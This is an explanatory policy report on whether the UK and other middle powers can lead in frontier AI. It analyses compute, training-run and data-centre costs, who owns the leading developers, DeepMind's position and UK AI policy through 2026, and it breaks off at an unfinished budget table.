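# Can the UK Lead in Frontier AI, and Where Can Middle Powers Lead Instead?

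## Frontier AI, computing power and the middle powers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It can hold a conversation, write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas earlier AI systems usually did a single job. Nearly all frontier models come from a handful of American and Chinese companies, and everyone else buys access to them or downloads those that developers publish. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) describes this as a problem for the UK because it is unclear whether, or on what terms, the country will be able to use systems that could change its economic prospects and national power.

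The UK could try to build frontier models. It could also aim to lead in something else, such as testing models, writing standards or using AI in particular industries. Other middle powers face the same choice. How realistic each option is depends heavily on compute, the processing capacity used to create and run AI. People measure compute in operations, chips or money.

### How developers make a frontier model

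Modern AI models are neural networks, made up of layers of simple calculating units. Every connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. The network gets its weights from training, not from programmers writing them by hand. In training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this for billions or trillions of examples.

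The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues with advice from the nominees of 29 nations, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the network processes all of this data and acquires a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the resulting "base model" for particular uses. They may train it further on examples from one field, such as X-ray images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer, which takes much less human labour.

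A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, and the final run is the one that produces the released model. The final run gets most of the public attention but uses a minor part of the compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went on final runs, including both pre-training and post-training. The share was about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that were never released. The sample is small and each estimate has a wide margin of error, but all three companies spent far more on this other work than on final runs.

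Inference means running a finished model to answer users or do tasks. It once needed little computation per question. "Reasoning systems" need more because they generate a series of intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps have brought large improvements in mathematics, coding and science. AI agents increase the demand for computation further. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser so that it can plan and act over many steps with little supervision, and every step requires more inference.

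### What chips and data centres do

Training and inference both consist of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which a machine can do in parallel. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, suits this well because it performs thousands of them at once. Nvidia is the best-known maker, and Google designs a rival type, the TPU. A data centre houses the chips, powers and cools them, and links them closely enough for many thousands to work on one model. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

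According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some 17 times as many as two years earlier. Its power capacity was 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 capacity for research and training, and the other half for inference for around a billion users.

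A developer does not have to own its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The companies with the largest fleets of data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta. The first four rent out much of their capacity, while Meta built its data centres mainly for its own services. Countries can also combine different sources of computing power. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) distinguishes sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates, from domestic compute, which private firms own and run inside the country, and international compute, which a country can use through agreements with partners. The government expects sovereign compute to be the smallest of the three.

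### Why more compute has meant more capability

A bigger network can represent more patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to find. Both add to the number of operations in a training run, which researchers commonly estimate like this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling both the number of parameters and the number of tokens quadruples the number of operations.

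A model's performance tends to rise fairly regularly with the total compute used to train it, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of AI's progress this pattern explains, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the effect of training compute from progress shared across the field, advantages specific to one company and differences between individual models. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%.

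Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the differences in performance, but it mattered far more for the best models. Their training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while the field's shared improvements in technique contributed a factor of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of the best early model to compute, and 88% for the best late one. Technique counted for more among small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach one fixed and rather low score fell 50-fold. A latecomer can thus match old results with far less compute, but that does not let it catch up with the companies whose compute keeps growing.

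These figures stop in March 2025, rest mainly on one test and count only the operations in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements have since come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a system is used. These methods also require chips, because reasoning systems take more compute both to train and to run. The newer methods have therefore spread the demand for compute over more stages, and there is little sign that they have reduced it.

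### Who builds the leading models

The five AI developers that use the most compute are American-owned, at least among those for which Epoch AI has published estimates. The estimated ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta, because outsiders cannot see how each parent company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business.

| Developer | Country of control | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
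|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | United States (headquarters in London) | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | United States | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

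The Chinese developers are missing from these estimates. The main ones are Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. Their models come close to the American ones. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each.

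Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models closed, and customers can reach them only through the company's own website or programming interface. This matters a good deal to a country without a frontier developer, because a company can withdraw access to a closed model but cannot recall open weights after releasing them. That loss of control also makes an open model's safeguards easier to remove and its misuse harder to trace.

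Analysts usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag in cybersecurity skills is longer, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. All these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but have not released.

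Distillation helps to keep the gap short. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which can belong to somebody else. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. The method is cheap, but it needs a stronger model to copy from, so a developer cannot use it directly to advance the frontier.

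### Which countries are middle powers

"Middle power" is an old diplomatic term for a state that ranks below the great powers but has enough wealth and standing to influence events, often by acting with others. In discussions of AI, it refers to a state with a capable economy and government but no control over frontier AI development. The usual examples are the UK, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and many writers would add Germany and Australia. India is harder to place because of its size, and the European Union because it is a union of states.

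A country can have AI developers and still belong to this group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Mistral 3.1 from France, Command A from Canada, EXAONE 4.0 from South Korea and Apertus from Switzerland among its examples of language models. These are serious general-purpose models, but their developers do not set the frontier. Hosting a frontier laboratory does not settle whether the UK belongs to the group either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, but its American parent company makes the decisions about its budget and chips.

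Like other middle powers, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not control a frontier developer, and they depend on American chips that need export licences from Washington. But their sovereign wealth funds can pay for data centres on a scale that few European treasuries could consider, and they have abundant energy to run them. The UK government's action plan, by contrast, calls the UK "a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation". The Gulf states lack the deep base of universities, companies and experienced researchers that Britain or Japan can draw on. A strategy that suits one of these two groups may therefore be useless to the other.

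### UK governments and AI policy since 2023

British policy on AI has passed through three prime ministers and a reorganisation of Whitehall in three years. The main dates are these:

- November 2023: Under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the nations present mandated the series of reports that Bengio and colleagues continue.
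- November 2023: The government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that tests frontier models.
- July 2024: The Labour Party under Keir Starmer won a general election and took office.
- 13 January 2025: The UK government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in which Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur whom ministers had commissioned, recommended more computing infrastructure, faster adoption of AI and support for British "national champions" in the industry.
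- February 2025: The government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, which kept the initials.
- 20 July 2026: Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, succeeded Starmer and became the seventh prime minister since 2016, as Lawless (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*.
- 22 July 2026: Burnham shared out the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among other departments, renamed the Department for Business and Trade the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).
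- 24 July 2026: The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, as chair of the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, which directs AI strategy under Kanishka Narayan, a minister for AI who attends Cabinet.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI under his own chairmanship and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK presides over the G20 in 2027, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

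## What it means for a country to lead in AI

"Leading in AI" can mean several different achievements, and a country can have some without the others. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) ranks the UK "a distant third" behind the US and China. That ranking is plausible if it refers to the researchers and companies working in the country, but hard to defend if it refers to ownership of the best models, because no British-owned company is among the main developers.

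### Five kinds of leadership

| Kind of leadership | A country has it if |
|---|---|
| Location | people and machines inside its borders produce the best models |
| Ownership | its citizens, companies or government own the developers, take the profits and choose the managers |
| Legal power | its government can give a developer orders that the developer cannot escape by refusing or moving |
| Assured use | its public services and businesses can keep using capable models when a supplier or a foreign government objects |
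| Shaping | other countries and companies build or govern AI differently because of what it does |

A model's location can be ambiguous, because its researchers can be in one country and its chips in another. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is acquiring chips, and was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres. Chatham House says the UAE gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI. The country will host some of the world's largest AI facilities, but the models will be American.

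Legal power depends on where a company has its people, property and customers. The US government has a great deal of it over the five largest developers. The European Union owns none of these companies but has some legal power over them, because it can fine them or shut them out of a large market. A country can also have plenty of technology and little legal power, which is how the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, sees the UK. In its view, Britain has access to advanced systems, but a government is still vulnerable if it cannot audit the algorithms in its energy grids or contest the terms on its healthcare data.

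Assured use is a separate test because a country that has access to AI now may lose it later. The UK has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere, but *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, notes that none is binding. It also compares AI with vaccines. AstraZeneca's presence in Britain helped when other countries restricted vaccine exports early in the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas a foreign supplier can switch off an AI service remotely and at once. According to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), middle powers are realising that their access to US technology may be less stable than they had assumed. A country can get assured use without owning a developer if it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on chips within its borders, though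 the model will be some months behind the best and usable only until the chips wear out.

A country can help shape how AI is governed without having its own chips or developers, but it needs others to cooperate. The Bletchley summit is the usual British example. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the UK can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, if the US and China take part.

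In a 2026 statement, reprinted by Caithness Business as *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the British government defines AI sovereignty as having fewer excessive dependencies and more resilience in key national priorities. It wants Britain to gain leverage by becoming an "indispensable partner" to others, and says little about having the best models. These aims mostly concern assured use, legal power and shaping, so failing to build a frontier model would not by itself defeat them.

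### What Britain has in Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the main reason to think Britain already leads, but it meets the five tests very unevenly. The company was incorporated on 23 September 2010 and has its registered office in London, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, notes that the British government of the day made no formal statement about the sale.

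The British company DeepMind now works as a contractor for its owner, Google's parent group Alphabet. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 record a turnover of £1,325 million, all of it paid by other Alphabet companies for research and development. Those companies also employ the staff, and they charged DeepMind £1,012 million for staff and related costs. Its only physical property was furniture and fittings worth £176,000.

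The company's energy use shows that it does little of the computing itself. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. At the ratio of power to chips in OpenAI's data centres, that would run fewer than 1,000 H100s, even if none of the electricity went to offices. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind as a whole, a year later, is 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The chips that train Gemini, Google's main family of models, must therefore belong to other parts of Google, most of whose data centres are in the United States.

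Britain still gains a good deal from the arrangement. The accounts show a tax charge of £57 million, about half of it current tax and the rest an accounting entry for deferred tax. Income tax on the researchers' salaries probably brings in much more, given the size of the staff bill. The laboratory also draws skilled people to London. A 2025 Chatham House article describes the city's King's Cross area as a hub of start-ups, large technology companies and research institutes.

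Some of these people later start or join other companies. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery spin-off in London, was reportedly seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion (Koopman, 2026, *Google DeepMind's London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation*). David Silver, a distinguished researcher at the London office, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. However, ai@cam argues that Britain's research system produces world-class work that mostly builds capabilities for overseas businesses, partly because public services buy from established foreign suppliers and leave domestic firms short of customers.

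Governments and frontier AI companies influence each other. According to the New Statesman (2026), Patrick Vallance, then science minister, brought DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis to a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which ministers agreed on their commitment to AI. Few governments can get a frontier developer's chief executive to a meeting so easily, but the same access lets the company influence ministers. The leaders of a company based in London also do not necessarily advocate British leadership. MediaPost's *Google DeepMind CEO Calls For U.S.-Led AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Hassabis called for American-led oversight of AI in July 2026.

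Britain does not control where Google puts its managers, researchers or safety staff. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to its Mountain View headquarters, in charge of its AI research and operations. Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman, based in a new London office. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads a major AI coding project, also moved from the UK to California. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports competing explanations for Hassabis's change of role, but under all of them Gemini is no longer controlled from London.

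Google also moved a responsible AI team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports internal worries that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. These were ordinary management decisions, and no British authority had to approve them.

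### Could Britain take control in an emergency?

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that US companies will probably develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that it will run in US data centres under US jurisdiction. One Forethought reader replied that DeepMind and Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, are still UK-registered companies, so Britain has "a few nuclear options to take them over".

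The comment does not name a law, but Parliament can pass one quickly. On a single Saturday in April 2025, it passed a law giving ministers the power to direct the running of British Steel's Chinese-owned plant at Scunthorpe. Existing takeover law would be less useful. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review and block sales of sensitive businesses, but only those completed since November 2020, more than six years after Google bought DeepMind.

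Little of what makes DeepMind valuable would stay in British hands if the government took it over, unlike a blast furnace in Scunthorpe, which stays there whoever runs it. If ministers took the company's shares, they would get assets of £687 million, according to its 2024 accounts. But other Alphabet companies owed £459 million of that, and another £212 million was tax due back to the company, so the government would mostly own debts owed by Google and by the government itself. It would not become the researchers' employer either. Ministers could offer those in Britain new jobs, but could hardly force them to do inventive work, and Google could offer them jobs elsewhere.

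The weights are even harder to obtain. If they are on servers abroad, people outside Britain would have to hand them over, and the US government could forbid it. If ministers found a copy in London, they would need a large number of chips to run it for the whole country. They would also have only that version of the model, and other developers would release better ones within months.

Washington would probably retaliate. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the US has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes, and a tax is far milder than seizing an American company's laboratory. American technology companies also announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the 2025 UK-US technology agreement, and a seizure would give them a reason to reconsider.

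The UK's legal power over DeepMind is therefore more useful for restricting the lab's work than for securing access to its models. Parliament could require inspections of the London laboratory or ban a dangerous kind of research there, but it could not compel Google's American operations to keep supplying a model.

Arm has its headquarters and many of its engineers in Britain, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of the company. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, which use them in nearly all smartphones and many data-centre servers. SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and kept about 90% of the shares when Arm listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York in 2023.

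Seizing Arm would bring in valuable intellectual property but would not produce an AI model. Licensees already have the designs for their current chips, and factories abroad make those chips. Customers who no longer trusted Arm would put more effort into alternatives such as RISC-V, a free and open standard for processors. Arm's designs are also mostly for general-purpose processors, while GPUs and TPUs do most of the calculation in AI. Arm is probably worth more to Britain as a bargaining asset if nobody seizes it.

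France has more influence over Mistral than Britain has over DeepMind. Mistral's founders run it from Paris, and its largest shareholder since 2025 has been ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. French ministers and courts can reach its management directly, and anyone can keep the open-weight models it has released. But Mistral is a weaker developer than DeepMind, with models that trail the frontier, and it depends on American chips. France's position is better than Britain's for a country that mainly fears losing access to AI, but worse for one that mainly wants its researchers to work on the most advanced systems.

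### The case against a British bid

A British bid for the frontier would mean building models as good as the best in the world, in Britain and under British ownership. The case against it has six premises:

1. Leading in capability requires compute near the frontier's level.
2. The UK cannot pay for that much compute.
3. The leaders' advantage sustains itself, so a latecomer does not catch up by waiting.
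4. No cheaper route reaches the frontier.
5. Other kinds of leadership are open to the UK.
6. Those kinds are worth having even without frontier models.

Together, the first four claims imply that a British bid to lead in frontier AI would fail. The last two imply that Britain has something better to do. Someone could accept that the bid would fail but doubt that testing, standards or specialised industries would get the country very far. If that doubt is correct, Britain still should not make the bid, but it has no good alternative.

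Whether the frontier requires enormous compute and whether a cheaper method exists are questions of fact. The claim that the leaders' advantage sustains itself is also factual, but it is partly a forecast. Powell, an expert at the British think tank IPPR, told PoliticsHome that ministers have little time left to act before the dominance of a few players in AI becomes permanent. That warning only partly supports the claim, because it implies that the leaders' position is not yet secure, and it could even be used to argue for bidding now.

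The claim that Britain "cannot pay" is partly factual and partly a value judgement. Google alone pledged to spend up to $205 billion (roughly £150 billion) on capital projects for AI in 2026. The British state spends well over £1 trillion a year, so it could raise a similar sum if it taxed, borrowed and cut enough. How much lenders would provide, and at what interest rate, is a factual question, but it takes a value judgement to decide whether a frontier model would be worth giving up spending on hospitals, pensions or defence.

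The fifth premise is largely empirical, since it depends on what other countries leave open and whether they cooperate. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht thinks the most promising course is to find a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to build economic and foreign policy around it. Leicht warns that most middle powers do not yet have such a plan.

Values matter most in the sixth premise. Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wants the UK to have its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems. He is asking for assured use, which a model somewhat behind the frontier might provide. How far behind is acceptable depends on the task. A slightly older model may be good enough for summarising hospital records,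 but Leicht argues that middle powers need access to the best foreign defensive capabilities to be safe from AI-powered threats.

The most serious challenge to the sixth premise comes from people who expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful. Forethought's essay considers a future in which the US produces 99% of world output. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives middle powers a slim chance of competing in a race to superintelligence and little ability on their own to make a superpower stop. It calls allying with one superpower the "Vassal's Wager", a bet that the ally will win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. In such a world, a successful niche in AI for law or medicine would not protect a country much. The same forecast would also weaken the second premise, because it would justify far greater sacrifices to pay for a frontier model. But it would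 not reduce the need for compute, slow the leaders down or provide a cheaper method.

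## What it costs to build a frontier model

The first two premises of the case against a British bid are that leading requires near-frontier levels of compute and that the UK cannot pay for them. Both are hard to judge because published figures for the cost of a frontier model range from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions. The low figures usually cover a single training run and include only the depreciation of the chips used. The high figures cover everything a developer spends on computing in a year, including serving its customers.

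### The price of one training run

Every chip has a peak speed, the largest number of operations it can perform in a second. In practice it manages only part of that, because it has to wait for data from its memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that it achieves. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so:

chip-hours = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

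cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is enough to train a model with 2 trillion parameters on about 42 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when it stores each number in 16 bits, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The run therefore needs about 350 million chip-hours and costs $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in about 146 days.

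| Inputs | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 351 million | $0.70 billion |
| Utilisation of 20% | 702 million | $1.40 billion |
| 8-bit numbers, same utilisation | 175 million | $0.35 billion |
| Price of $3 an hour | 351 million | $1.05 billion |
| Ten times the operations | 3.5 billion | $7.0 billion |

The 8-bit row uses the peak speed given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 1,979 trillion operations a second, which is twice the 16-bit speed. Few developers would actually halve their chip time, because some steps need greater precision and faster arithmetic leaves the chips idle for longer between deliveries of data.

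Utilisation of 40% is somewhat optimistic. When Denain and Wu used this formula to estimate the cost of Chinese developers' runs, they assumed 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour, partly because those developers' chips had slower memory and connections than an H100. With those ranges, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations costs between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning uses chips even less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. If it made up a fifth of the operations and ran at 10% utilisation, it would take as many chip-hours as the rest of the run, raising the total cost from $700 million to $1.1 billion.

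The British state could afford any of these sums. At $1.37 to the pound, $700 million is about £510 million, or 2.5% of the roughly £20 billion the government budgeted for research and development in 2025–26. If the final training run were the only cost of a frontier model, the second premise would be false.

### Training costs up to 2024

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, is the best historical study. It estimated the cost of the final training runs of 45 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. It found that the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). The most expensive run of 2017, for DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $600,000. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million.

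That $40 million is an amortised cost, covering electricity and the value the chips lost during training, assuming the owner keeps using them afterwards. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, 20 times as much. A newcomer has to raise the larger sum or rent hardware from someone who has already bought it. When Cottier and colleagues used cloud rental prices instead, their cost estimates were about twice as high on average, but the growth rate was nearly the same. They warn that any single estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or four, or five for models trained on Google's chips, so the trend is more reliable than the individual figures.

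For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, they also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments and salaries. Hardware accounted for 47–65% of it, research staff for 29–49% and energy for only 2–6%. Much of the staff cost was equity, and excluding it lowered the staff share to 22–33%. This is awkward for a state laboratory, because a start-up can pay researchers partly in shares that may become very valuable, while a public body would have to pay in cash or accept that some will go elsewhere.

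The study forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The leading developers do not publish what a run costs, so outsiders cannot check this directly, but the developers' total spending suggests the forecast was about right or slightly cautious. OpenAI's final training runs together cost about $500 million in 2024, and the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, and a tenth of the research half went to final runs, OpenAI would spend $2.5 billion on final runs that year, spread over several models.

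### Why the final run understates the bill

Final runs took only a minority of research spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, because a developer first has to find out which ideas work at a large scale. Their estimates rest on these periods and sources:

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share on final runs | Basis for the spending figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
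| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | outside estimate |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | stock-market listing documents |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | stock-market listing documents |

They matched each period with the models the company released about three months later, because firms pay for computing well before a release. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, the figure drops to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. The shares measure spending, not computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

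Applied to the $700 million run, these shares imply a research bill of $3.1 billion to $7.3 billion. The 2024 study assumed that development takes only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, while the newer figures imply 4 to 10 times. The two ranges are not quite comparable, because a company's research budget also covers work that never leads to a model. But a developer has to pay for that work too, since it cannot tell in advance which work will lead to one.

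A company that copies what has already worked can skip many of these experiments, which is partly why Z.ai and MiniMax use only a few per cent of OpenAI's research compute. A country that wanted to lead would have to run the experiments itself, because it would have no one to copy.

### What developers spend now

Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed available, because the company filed to sell shares in October 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, citing the amended filing, reports that the company spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $18.808 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025. In the whole of 2023 it spent $433 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

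Part of this money pays for inference, which means running the models for customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The smaller Chinese companies spent a larger share on research. Z.ai put 59% of its spending in the first half of 2025 into research compute and only 3% into inference.

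Compute costs more when a company needs it quickly. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts, and had booked $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Anthropic has signed long contracts to avoid such prices in future. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) puts its total commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031, and $69.8 billion is due within a year of September 2026.

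OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect a longer-term compute bill of around $600 billion, and by July the projection had risen to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says 856bn* (2026).

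These sums are good evidence for the first premise, but they overstate what a challenger would need, because OpenAI also has around a billion users to serve. If about half of its compute still goes to research and training, as in 2025, matching its effort to improve its models would cost about $25 billion a year. Anthropic has every reason to economise, yet it paid a premium for extra chips at short notice and accepted a loss. Some of those chips served customers, but a company that had found a much cheaper way to stay at the frontier would be unlikely to commit to $895 billion of spending.

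### The cost of a one-gigawatt data centre

Data-centre companies measure their sites by electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can hold. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the power needed to train Gemini Ultra, Google's leading model of 2023, at about 35 megawatts. Frontier developers now plan in gigawatts (thousands of megawatts).

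Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate is for an American site that a hyperscaler owns and equips with Nvidia's GB200 servers, which are a generation newer than the H100. The full gigawatt powers the computing equipment. Epoch AI also gives a total yearly cost of $8.5 billion, which spreads the construction cost over the working life of the equipment and adds a return on the capital. That total rises to $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

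Electricity matters less than public debate suggests. The site's electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, using Epoch AI's inputs: a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers drawing 71% of their maximum power on average, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads. Doubling the electricity price would add only about 7% to the site's total yearly cost. Expensive power puts a country at a disadvantage, but chips are the main expense and cost much the same everywhere.

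Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, because some of a facility's power goes to cooling and other overheads. Recent deals point to the upper end. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the loans behind Anthropic's own infrastructure programme include $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Adding the chip and data centre loans per gigawatt gives about $45 billion in debt alone.

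Anthropic was able to lease computing infrastructure instead of buying it outright. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

### An annual budget for a British developer

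Suppose a British company, with or without state money, set out to run one gigawatt of computing. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's data centres, this is about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly what Meta's AI laboratory had at the end of 2025. The target is modest compared with the five or six gigawatts that some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have each by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

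The estimates for a one-gigawatt site apply if the company buys the data centre, but it could also rent the capacity. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If its capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts over the year, it paid around $13 billion per gigawatt, or $1.65 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with roughly a dollar for an owner. The rental price also covers the supplier's profit and the risk that its chips will soon be out of date.

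The company also has to pay for staff, training data, security, offices and sales, however it gets its chips. The budget below allows $3 billion for these, close to what Anthropic spent on them in 2025.

| Annual cost | Buying the data centre | Renting the capacity |
|---|---|---|
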